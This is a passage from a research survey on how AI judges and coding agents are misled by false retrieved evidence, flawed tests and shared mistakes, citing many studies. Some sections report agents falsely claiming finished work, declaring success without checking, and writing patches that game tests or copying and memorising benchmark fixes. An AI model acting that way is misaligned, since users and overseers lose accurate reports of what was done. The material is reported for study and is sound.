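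### False evidence against a correct memory

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, studied the opposite failure, in which a model gives up a correct judgment because of false evidence. They took 250 false claims from existing misinformation datasets. GPT-4.1, which had recognised all the claims as false, then wrote evidence for each one and revised it over several rounds to make it more credible. Other models rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or lower counted as a correct rejection.

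GPT-5 rejected 96.0% of the claims without evidence and 94.0% with the unrevised evidence. After two rounds of revision, it rejected 58.8%. Three more rounds lowered this only slightly, to 54.4%.

The drop was larger on claims the team had created by distorting news articles. On the subtlest of these, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 95.3% to 25.6% after three rounds. This result is harder to interpret because GPT-5 could not search and did not have the original article. Someone who knows little about a subject may reasonably believe a claim more after reading several credible reports. The result on the 250 existing claims is more worrying because GPT-5 had rejected nearly all of them without help.

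More reasoning did not help the models reject the claims. Qwen-turbo rejected 55.0% of the subtlest ones with its reasoning mode off and 29.4% with it on. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may favour consistency with the evidence they are given over what they learned in training.

As a defence, the team had a second model read the evidence and add a warning about the evidence's purpose. With GPT-5 in both roles, accuracy on the subtlest claims rose from 25.6% to 47.5%. But the team instructed the second model to warn whenever the evidence implied that the claim was true, so good evidence for a true claim would also call for a warning. They tested only false claims, so their results don't show how many true claims the warnings would lead a model to reject.

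A false search result can make models much less accurate even when they can compare it with other pages. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, tested this with 15,476 articles on 77 websites across four invented worlds, so that models could not answer from memory. They placed one false article at the top of the first search results and left all the true articles available. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%.

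The models hardly searched more when the false article was present. GPT-5 made an average of 6.6 searches and page reads per question with the article and 6.5 without it, and the models remained confident in their wrong answers. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. Only a few people took part, but their scores show that the available articles were enough to find the right answers.

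These models are older, but newer ones still have the problem. *DRNOISE* (2026) reports a similar test in which one ordinary-looking document stated a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 66–88 percentage points in four models that had done well without the document, and by 48 points for GPT-5.4 in a different research system.

Even correct pages can lead a model to abandon a correct answer. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 100 questions about common misconceptions, of which the model answered 74 correctly from memory. It got 56.8% of those 74 wrong when given three false passages and 37.8% wrong when given three passages from Wikipedia. Yigit-Sert suggests that noisy or incomplete passages contributed to the errors with Wikipedia passages. Without the Wikipedia condition, false information would have seemed responsible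 for all the errors.

### True evidence for a different question

A page can also mislead a model when everything on it is true, like the page about the Forth Road Bridge in a search about the railway bridge. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for cases in which a model answers a question with true evidence for a similar one. In their example, a model asked for the official Best Picture winner names the film that the presenters first announced by mistake.

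The team took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and had GPT-5.4 write similar questions with different answers. They then asked three models the original questions, but added pages to the search results that correctly answered the new questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 17.3 points, from 69.3% to 52.0%, for the research model Tongyi DeepResearch on the XBench benchmark.

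Gemini 3 Flash lost only 3.3 points on the same benchmark. The added pages always appeared in both models' search results, but in a sample of 100 runs per model, Tongyi opened at least one of them in 74 runs and Gemini in two. Walters and colleagues found that models made fewer mistakes when they opened pages, but this benefit depends on choosing the right pages.

Models were more likely to adopt the other question's answer in cases they had got wrong without the added pages. On XBench, Tongyi adopted it in 41.3% of those cases, and in 20.7% of the cases it had got right. The added pages sometimes helped. Gemini's accuracy on another benchmark rose from 43.0% to 52.3% with them, and in at least one case it used the other question's answer as a clue to the right one.

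This kind of error is hard to filter out because the page is accurate and its source may be excellent. Even a curated source would not prevent it. The judge has to check that the page answers the exact question.

### Why a fix for one failure can worsen the other

Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, explain the trade-off with a simple formula. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and declining to answer scores 0. Let π be the share of cases in which the retrieved evidence is right. If a model follows a fixed rule for choosing between evidence and memory, its average score is

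S = π·S_right + (1−π)·S_wrong

where S_right is its average score when the evidence is right and S_wrong its average when the evidence is wrong.

How closely a model should follow retrieved pages depends on how often those pages are right. Suppose one model nearly always follows the page and scores 0.7 when the page is right and −0.6 when it is wrong. A more cautious model scores 0.4 and −0.1. If 90% of pages are right, the trusting model averages 0.57 and the cautious model 0.35. If only half are right, the trusting model averages 0.05 and the cautious model 0.15. The two are equal when 62.5% of pages are right.

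AdaCAD gives a retrieved page more weight the more it disagrees with the model, measured by how much the page changes the model's predictions. With Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the score from 0.56 to 0.67 when the evidence was right. But in 267 cases where the evidence was wrong and the model knew the right answer, the model answered wrongly 69.7% of the time with AdaCAD, compared with 19.9% without it.

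The size of a disagreement between the model and the evidence doesn't show which is right. When the evidence was wrong, AdaCAD's average weight was nearly the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367).

Pham Van and Tran built a system that also uses an estimate of π, supplied by the user, and its own estimate of how reliable each remembered fact is, based partly on how many of six attempts produce it. On their own benchmark, the system scored 0.45 with a Qwen model, compared with 0.29 for the best existing method. On questions about housing law, where the model was usually wrong, it scored 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the ordinary model.

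This rule, like others that rely on a model's certainty, may fail on misconceptions that models share, because a model could give the same popular falsehood in all six attempts.

ClashEval, a 2024 benchmark, showed that false passages could override a model's correct answers. Lai and Huang (2026) show in *FutureBench* that instructing a model to check a passage can make this worse. They gave models true and false passages about news events from before the models' training cutoffs. One instruction was to use both the passage and the model's own knowledge and, if they conflicted, to give the answer the model believed. The other was to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then either answer from it or decline.

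| Model and instruction | Adopted the false answer from a false passage | Answered correctly with a true passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, use both sources | 42.7% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.1, check the passage | 74.8% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini, use both sources | 33.9% | 85.8% |
| o4-mini, check the passage | 87.0% | 64.2% |

Telling the model to check the passage made results worse with both false and true passages. False passages passed the check because they can be coherent and relevant, and the model then had to answer from them even if it remembered the correct answer. With true passages, nearly all the lost correct answers were cases where the model declined to answer.

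Giving the passage priority, rather than asking for a check, seems to cause the damage. On 902 questions about more recent events, o4-mini adopted 82.3% of false answers when told to use both sources. It adopted 97.3% when the instruction gave the passage priority without asking for a check, and 95.6% when the instruction did both. The instructions also differed in wording, so the comparison isn't exact.

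Lai and Huang also tried warning models that the passage might be misleading and telling them to put their own knowledge first. On the older events, GPT-5.1 recovered 98.9% of the correct answers it had lost to false passages under the checking instruction, and its accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point. o4-mini had little knowledge of the recent events, and it still adopted 75.2% of false answers there, while its accuracy with true passages fell by 2.5 points.

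A model told to favour its memory would also keep misconceptions it shares with other models, even when a retrieved page corrects them. Training a model only on misleading material can create a similar problem by teaching it to distrust all the material it receives, according to *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026). The paper proposes adding matching examples with correct material, so that training penalises the model for rejecting it.

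### Measures that researchers have tested

In the test by Walters and colleagues, supplying the right page removed nearly all of Gemma's and gpt-oss-20b's errors, but someone has to know which page is right. The measures below leave that judgment to the model and have smaller effects.

By the time a model has read several pages, the question may be thousands of words back. Walters and colleagues tried repeating the full prompt after each page that a model opened. The task was to find the one outdated line in a list of facts, and they re-ran only the cases that had failed. The change fixed 41 of 157 failures (26.1%), including 16 of 61 for Qwen but only one of 22 for Gemma without reasoning. Some of these cases might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, and the test could not show whether repeating the prompt would make correct answers wrong.

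**Checking each condition in the question.** Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to keep the original question fixed and to state exactly what each piece of evidence supported before using it. This reduced how often the model adopted the similar question's answer, from 20.7% of runs to 14.3%. Its accuracy with the added pages rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, so avoiding that wrong answer did not usually lead to the right one. Accuracy without the added pages was almost unchanged, which suggests the instruction did little harm.

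**Requiring a supporting passage.** A judge may accept a citation because the page is about the right topic. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) describes a prompt that instructs the judge to check whether the cited page supports the claim and contains any quoted words. On harder examples, the prompt raised recall (the share of target cases a model finds) by 9.7–27.8 percentage points in the first dataset and 6.5–35.5 in the second, depending on the model. The gain was under one point on the easy examples in the first dataset, where most models already scored above 95%. Recall does not measure how often the stricter prompt raises false alarms.

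**Forcing quotations to be exact.** Signé (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, restricts a model's marked quotations to text that appears word for word in the retrieved document. This raised the share of exactly correct answers but made the output somewhat less fluent. It prevents invented quotations, but a model can still accurately quote a false page or quote a true sentence about the wrong subject.

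## Running code and tests

Running a program gives different evidence from retrieving a page. The computer works out the output from the code and the input, so a false belief that every model shares can't change the result.

A *test* runs a program on a chosen input and compares the actual output with the expected output. A *test suite* is a collection of tests. The *test oracle* is whatever determines what the output should be. It may be a number that a developer typed into the test, a rule in the customer's request, an earlier version of the program, or a person who looks at the result. The computer supplies only the actual output, so a test with a wrong oracle can wrongly pass or fail the program every time.

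Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*. A user asked for a poem of at least 350 words, and that limit is the oracle. One judge, working from the text alone, put the poem at 392 words and accepted it. Another counted 321 words with a short Python script and rejected it.

In another example, Qwen3-8B had to choose between two letters that were supposed to be all in capitals and contain at least 40 Os. Without a tool, it counted 23 Os in the first letter and 20 in the second, then chose the second because it had "more". A script counted 58 and 60, and also showed that the second letter was not all in capitals, so the first was the right choice.

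A script still checks only what its code specifies. The word counter split the poem at spaces, so it would count "well-known" as one word. That hardly matters when a poem is 29 words short, but it could change the result when the count is close to the required length.

### Training a judge to write checks

Giving a judge Python does little by itself to improve its accuracy. Findeis and colleagues found that GPT-4o gained nothing from unguided tools, and Xu and colleagues found much the same with Qwen3-8B. The table shows how often the judge picked the better of two answers on three benchmarks. The first covers maths, science, coding and instruction-following, the second only instruction-following, and the third only code.

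| Judge | PPE Correctness | IFBench | CodeJudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, text only | 65.5% | 61.3% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-8B with Python, untrained | 65.7% | 52.5% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-8B with Python, trained (TIR-Judge-Zero) | 75.7% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

The team's training system, TIR-Judge, uses reinforcement learning on about 26,000 sets of answers in which one is known to be better. For each set, the model can write code, read the output and write more code before giving a verdict. It earns the full reward of 1 only if the verdict is right, the format is correct, and the code runs without errors in at most three calls. A right verdict with faulty code or format earns 0.1, and a wrong verdict earns nothing. On chat and safety prompts, the model earns the full reward only if it runs no code, which discourages pointless checks.

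TIR-Judge-Zero, which learned only from its own successes, did about as well as a version of TIR-Judge that first imitated successful examples from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The trained judges beat strong judges that reason in text by up to 7.7% when comparing two answers and up to 6.4% when scoring answers one at a time.

Some of this improvement comes from the training rather than from Python. To separate the two effects, the team trained a text-only judge on the same data. The judge with Python did better on reasoning and instruction-following, while the text-only judge did slightly better on chat and safety, where there is little to compute.

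### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

Suppose a shop needs a function that returns a product's average rating, or 0 if nobody has rated it. A model writes this:

```python
def average_rating(ratings):
    return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
```

Four tests give these results:

| Ratings | Right output | Actual output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Pass |
| 2, 4 | 3 | 3 | Pass |
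| 5, 3, 1 | 3 | 3 | Pass |
| None | 0 | Division-by-zero error | Fail |

The failure proves that the function is faulty, because it handles at least one input wrongly. The three passes show only that it works on those three lists. A thousand more tests with ordinary lists would add very little, since none would use an empty one.

Developers often measure *coverage*, the share of the code that a test suite runs. Here, the first three tests already run every line, so coverage is 100%. That figure doesn't reveal the fault, which is a missing line, because coverage measures only code that exists. A proof of correctness can apply to every possible input, but it depends on a correct statement of what the program should do.

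A failed test is evidence of a bug only if the test is valid. If the tester had entered 4 as the expected average of 2 and 4, a correct function would fail.

If two models both miss the case of a product with no ratings, both will approve this function. A test with an empty list exposes the mistake regardless of their verdict, but someone has to think of that test, and the model that missed the case when writing the code may miss it again when writing tests.

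### Weaker reviewers with test results

Omissions like this one are common in larger projects. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied *coding agents*, models that read a project's files, edit them and run commands. The main sample contains 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 at tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problem reports, or *issues*, in open-source Python projects. SWE-bench's official tests, which the agent could not see, rejected the agent's *patch*, or finished set of changes, in 101 of the attempts. In 76 of those, the agent had left out something the task required.

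One issue in Django, a framework for building websites, required making a search option reject any value other than True or False. GPT-5.4's patch included a test and added a line that checked whether the value was in the pair (True, False). Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the line still accepts 1. A reviewer could easily miss this error when reading the patch, but running the code with 1 exposes it.

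The team asked six older or smaller models to review the patches. With only the issue and the patch, Llama 3.1 8B accepted all nine omissions in a small development set. The team then tried giving reviewers organised but unchecked notes on the requirements and possible gaps, and finally the official test results. The table covers four of the reviewers on 122 held-out attempts.

| Reviewer | Defective patches rejected, unchecked notes | Good patches rejected, unchecked notes | Defective patches rejected, official results | Good patches rejected, official results |
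|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

With unchecked notes, the reviewers could barely distinguish good patches from defective ones, and Llama rejected the good ones slightly more often than the defective ones. With the official test results, every reviewer except Qwen 2.5 72B could tell them apart. These scores are an upper limit, because the same tests had decided which patches counted as defective, so the results already gave the reviewers the answer.

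In a separate set, Llama rejected 10 of 61 correct patches, claiming that the tests had failed when the evidence it was given showed that they had passed. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend that software act directly on a clear test result instead of asking a small model to interpret it.

Official tests don't exist for a new issue, so the team also tried generated ones. Their system first rejects empty patches and patches that introduce certain obvious code errors. It then works as follows:

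1. A model reads the issue and the patch and writes a test for the requested behaviour.
2. The system runs the test on the original code, where it must fail because that behaviour is missing. If the test passes, it can't distinguish the old code from a fix. If it fails because of a setup problem, the failure says nothing about the behaviour. The system discards the test in both cases.
3. The system runs the remaining tests on the patched code. It rejects the patch after a failure and accepts it after a pass.
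4. If there is no usable test, Llama reviews the patch.

When a generated test failed on the patched code, the patch was defective 82% of the time. When the test passed, the patch was acceptable only 30% of the time. About 30% of all attempts that changed any code were acceptable, so a pass gave almost no information about whether a patch was acceptable. A failure was only somewhat informative, because about 70% of those attempts were defective. The figures for failed and passed tests come from little more than 20 patches, because the automatic steps settled only 36 of 121 cases and about 15 of those were empty patches.

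In another Django task, the system accepted a bad patch. The generated test failed on the original code and passed on the agent's patch, as it should for a correct fix, but the patch failed the official suite. The generated test covered one of the faults that the official suite checks for, but not all of the required behaviour.

Overall, the system caught 76% of defective patches but rejected 66% of acceptable ones. Llama's reviews caused 19 of the 21 false rejections, so the main problem was the shortage of usable tests.

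### Human-written tests that reject correct work

Guo and colleagues treated the official tests as correct, but human-written tests also contain many errors. The developers of these projects wrote the tests to check one particular change, but SWE-bench uses them to grade any solution to the same issue, including solutions the developers never considered.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that engineers had screened for unfair tests. OpenAI audited 138 of them (27.6%), chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

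In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one test suite imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned. A working solution that used another name would fail with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.

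The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 had trouble with, and *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cautions against extending it to the whole benchmark. It does give a lower limit of 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 after estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). Some tests were again too strict, but for 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests were too weak, so an incomplete fix could pass.

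Tests that are too strict can make models appear to share mistakes, as wrong labels in a benchmark can. If five models solve the issue but don't guess the name `get_annotation`, all five fail the test. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, found that such tests are most common in the tasks that models fail most often. In a sample from SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks, 74% of the tasks that a small model never solved had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved.

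To find these tests, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol look for requirements that the issue didn't mention. A test counted as faulty only if the models could write a reasonable alternative fix that failed it when run. By this standard, 55% of 2,001 tasks had a faulty test. The models still decided which alternatives were reasonable, but results from repaired tasks support their judgment. In one task, adding a sentence to the description raised the small model's successes from zero to seven out of eight.

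### Wrong patches that pass

Audits of patches that had passed their tests found many that were wrong:

| Audit | Passing patches | Rejected or wrong | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchDiff | 877 | 68 (7.8%) | All of the project's own tests |
| *SWE-ABS* | 11,041 | 2,184 (19.8%) | New tests designed to expose wrong patches |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,854 | 484 (26.1%) | An input on which the patch breaks working behaviour |

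The percentages aren't directly comparable. The first two audits used submissions to SWE-bench Verified, while the third used patches that a small model wrote for SWE-Gym tasks. The third audit may also have counted some correct patches as wrong. When two members of the team checked 15 of the patches labelled wrong, one agreed with the label on 10 and the other on 12. But the audit's method also misses incomplete fixes that break nothing else.

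*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a two-stage method for strengthening a weak test suite. The first stage finds code that a patch affects but the existing tests never run, and adds tests for it. The second stage creates plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writes tests that reject them.

Stricter tests can also reject correct work more often. Wu and colleagues report that the *SWE-ABS* team inspected its new tests before the main evaluation and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the developers' own fix. The team revised or removed those tests.

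Sometimes even people can't tell whether a patch is wrong. Besides running the projects' own tests, the PatchDiff team compared each patch with the developers' fix on newly generated inputs. The two behaved differently for 260 of the 877 patches. According to Wu and colleagues, the team examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong and four correct. It could not decide on the other 51, because running the code showed what both versions did but the team had no way to establish which behaviour was right.

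When developers use tests as training rewards, models can learn to pass the tests rather than to write correct code. In one training batch that Zhang and colleagues examined, the only two fixes that passed were those that matched the original developers' wording of a warning, which the issue had not specified.

### Passing from memory

A model can also pass a test because it has memorized the published fix. SWE-bench's issues and solutions come from public projects, which many model developers use as training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark and found that all three could reproduce parts of some original fixes. Given a short hint from one issue, GPT-5.2 produced the exact code change. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a developer's comment word for word.

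This matters most when the tests are unfair. One Django problem required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't specify. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1. Such recall helps a model pass, but it isn't evidence that the model could solve a similar problem in unfamiliar code.

The test result is the same whether a model worked out the fix or remembered it. That hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the patch works, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to trust the model with new work. Several models may pass because they all learned the same fix, then all fail on a problem with no published answer.

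A model may be able to copy the fix instead of remembering it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history. New tasks and restricted access to that history reduce this problem but do not improve weak tests. Wu and colleagues point out that a new task can have a poor test suite, and that a model may have memorised a task whose test suite is good.

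### When a passing check is not a finished task

Even a good test can mislead if an agent takes a pass to mean more than it does. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with records of what the agents had done, and found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports.

They also analysed 339 such claims that agents had admitted after users challenged them. In 56 of these, the agent had treated an intermediate result as proof that something worked. For example, one agent repaired a plugin and tested it with a stand-in for the real application. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user it should start normally. When the user tried it in the real application, it hung.

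In another session, an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done". It had uploaded them to the wrong place, so the requested update did not include them. The tests were sound and had passed, but none checked where the changes were uploaded.

An agent's patch can create the evidence that makes the test pass. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a Django issue about *flushing*, which sends waiting output on immediately. Calling Django's flush command did not flush the underlying output. The official test wrote some text, called flush, wrote more text, and then checked whether the underlying output had been flushed at any point.

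Qwen3-Coder changed the write command so that every write also triggered a flush. The test passed because of these added flushes, but the flush command still did nothing. The fault appeared when Gao cleared the record after the first write and then called flush. The patch also caused an error with outputs that accepted text but had no flush command, which had worked before.

Agents often declare success without using evidence that they already have or could easily get. On the robot-control tasks in *RUIBench* (2026), 82.1% of Claude Code's failed attempts and 70.9% of Codex's ended with the agent claiming that the task was complete, usually without looking at the scene again. A fresh judge that saw only the final images the agents had already received recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's as false.

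More work after a passing test doesn't reliably improve a patch. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) replayed about 6,000 runs by eight open models and scored the patches at intermediate points with hidden tests. After its first passing test, Qwen3.6-27B ran another 18 commands on average. In one agent framework, it then submitted the patch it already had in 80–87% of cases. When it changed the patch, the changes repaired more than they broke, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's changes broke more than they repaired.

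An agent can't know when to stop if it hasn't been told what counts as success. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examines 45 tasks that the model Kimi K3 failed on Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of command-line work. None of the frameworks tested gave the agent the benchmark's acceptance criterion during the run, so the agent had to invent its own. It also produced the evidence for its final check.

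## When AI models write both the code and its tests

If one model writes both a program and the expected outputs in its tests, it can misread the requirement and put the same mistake in both. The tests then pass even though the program is wrong.

Suppose a car-hire firm rents only to drivers "over 18", and by this it means drivers aged 19 or more. People often use "over 18" to include 18-year-olds, so a model could easily write this:

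```python
def can_rent(age):
    return age >= 18
```

The model then writes three tests:

| Age | Firm's rule | Output the test expects | Actual output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Pass |
| 18 | Refuse | Accept | Accept | Pass |
| 19 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Pass |

A correct function, with `>` in place of `>=`, would fail the second test. The model chose the most useful age to test, since 18 is where the two readings give different answers. Only the test's expected output was wrong, and more tests based on the same reading wouldn't reveal the mistake.

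A test may expect the wrong result because the model looked at the finished code and copied its behaviour, or because the model read only the requirement and misunderstood it again. If the code is hidden from the model, it can't copy the behaviour, but it can still misunderstand the requirement.

### Tests written after faulty code

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much seeing the code affects the tests a model writes. Five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote programs for tasks from three Python benchmarks. The team kept programs that gave wrong outputs on some, but no more than half, of a benchmark's tests. For each task, they used the program that failed the fewest tests, so its fault was hard to find.

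The models then wrote tests for these programs. A test counted as detecting the fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's correct solution. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of faults, compared with about 25% when the model started afresh with only the task description. All five models did better without the code, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

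Showing a model the task description as well as the code hardly helped, and asking it to summarise the code first, reason step by step or check its own tests didn't help much either. Claude Haiku wrote almost 7,800 tests with the self-checking prompt and about 4,400 from the description alone, but the larger set found fewer faults.

The tests written from the description often triggered the faulty behaviour least, yet they detected the most faults. This suggests that models that saw the code often tried the right input but expected the wrong output, as in the test for age 18, though Konstantinou and colleagues did not check the expected outputs directly. Coverage wouldn't have revealed the problem, because most sets of tests ran at least 95% of the code's lines.

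About three quarters of the faults escaped even when the models hadn't seen the code. The team chose difficult faults, so this is not a general escape rate. The study doesn't show why the faults escaped. Some tests probably never tried an input that would have exposed the fault, while others may have repeated the original misunderstanding.

### Replacing the code with a description

In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) studied real bugs in 318 methods (small units of code) from open-source Java projects. They had a buggy and a fixed version of each method, so they could identify two kinds of test: *misguided tests*, which pass on the buggy version and fail on the fixed one, and *effective tests*, which do the opposite.

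One method was supposed to treat two pieces of text as equal if they contained the same characters, even if the program stored them in different formats. The buggy version returned "false" when the formats differed. A model shown this version wrote a test that expected "false".

The study tested eleven models, two of them both with and without reasoning. They wrote an average of 138 misguided tests and 104 effective ones from the buggy code, compared with 16 misguided and 304 effective from the fixed code. The models that wrote the most effective tests from fixed code also tended to write the most misguided tests from buggy code. This was partly because some models wrote more tests overall, but the pattern also held for percentages, with a correlation of 0.72. Skill at working out what code does may therefore make a model more likely to accept a bug as intended behaviour.

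In practice, nobody has the fixed version yet, and there may be no written requirement either. The team's remedy has two steps:

1. A model reads the code and describes what the method is meant to do.
2. A model writes tests from the description, without the code.

In a stronger version, the model is asked to look for likely mistakes first and then describe the corrected behaviour. The table gives the average number of tests per model.

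| What the test-writing model received | Misguided tests | Effective tests |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 138 | 104 |
| Buggy code and a description | 146 | 122 |
| Buggy code and an instruction to look for mistakes | 174 | 138 |
| Neither code nor description | 64 | 95 |
| Description only | 113 | 187 |
| Description only, written after looking for mistakes | 87 | 230 |
| Fixed code, for comparison | 16 | 304 |

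Giving the models the description instead of the code helped much more than giving them both. When they had neither, they had to guess, and many of their tests failed on both versions.

A bug can still pass from the code into the description. Two people inspected the stronger method's descriptions and found the original bug in 15% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 21% of those by Qwen3-Coder-Plus. Half of Gemini's faulty descriptions led to misguided tests, compared with 7% of its other descriptions. The stronger method increased the share of tests that failed on both versions from 16% to 18%, and someone would have to investigate those false alarms.

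This remedy relies on clues to the right behaviour, such as a method's name and the code around it. Nothing in `can_rent` suggests that the firm refuses 18-year-olds, so a model could describe the function sensibly and still get the rule wrong.

### Filters that keep the mistake

Some test-generation tools make the problem worse by discarding tests that fail. Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, gave two such tools, CoverAgent and CoverUp, 287 faulty programs written by students. CoverAgent rejected 470 tests that failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one, and so would have exposed the fault. CoverUp rejected 400 such tests.

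They also tried the tools on an old bug in SymPy, a mathematics library. For more than three years, its Morse code for the digit 1 lacked the opening dot. Both tools discarded tests that encoded a 1.

Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Meets Verification*, avoid copying by having a model write tests from the task description alone. To remove bad tests, the same model also writes several candidate programs. The system groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests and gives each group a score:

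score = number of tests passed × √(number of programs in the group)

It then keeps the tests that the highest-scoring group passes. The whole procedure raised the share of valid tests by up to 39% over simpler methods. Agreement helps if the model's mistakes vary between attempts, but it can favour a mistake that the model repeats.

Suppose nine of ten candidate programs accept 18-year-olds and one correctly refuses them. Eight of the ten tests don't involve the boundary, and every program passes them. Of the other two, one expects acceptance at 18 and the other expects refusal, so each program passes nine tests. The system multiplies the number of tests passed by the square root of the number of programs in the group. The group of nine scores 9 × √9 = 27 and the correct program scores 9 × √1 = 9, so the system discards the only test that could expose the error.

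### Twenty-seven programmers and one specification

Hiding the code would be a much stronger remedy if authors who worked separately made different mistakes. Engineers have relied on this assumption in *N-version programming*, a method for making critical software more reliable. Several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. All the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on.

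*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of this idea. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program checked radar points against 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. After every program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran each program on one million more inputs and compared its outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

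The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

One shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

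Supporters of N-version programming disputed the study, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper concluded that a system with several versions may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, but it did not dismiss the method.

The students had no equivalent of a shared pretraining corpus, although some may have used the same reference books. Their results show that a problem's difficulty alone can produce shared errors, so overlapping training data is not necessarily the cause when two models fail together.

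### Coding agents repeat the experiment

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to five coding-agent systems running 23 models in total. Each model attempted the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed 200 acceptance tests.

On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The team then took a majority vote within every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group.

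These results are compatible because voting removes failures that only one program in the group makes and leaves those that two or three make. The published figures fit a simple pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. There are 17,296 possible groups of three. Of these, 4,590 contain exactly two of the 18 programs and 816 contain three, so 5,406 groups fail on all 419 inputs. Averaged over all groups, that gives

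5,406 × 419 / 17,296 ≈ 131 failures

which matches the reported average. The worst group also failed on exactly 419 inputs.

Much of the benefit of voting came from one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. It accounts for 218 of the 387 failures in the single-program average, and the other two programs in a group of three nearly always outvoted it. Without this program, voting reduces the average from about 173 failures to 123, or by 29% instead of 66%.

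Programs written in different languages or by different agent systems still shared failures. In 81 pairs of programs in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The acceptance tests were unlikely to catch these failures. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests (0.999581²⁰⁰).

### Difficult passages and ambiguous ones

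Most of the shared failures came from two conditions that depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right method is to find the smallest circle that contains the points. Many programs instead found the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger.

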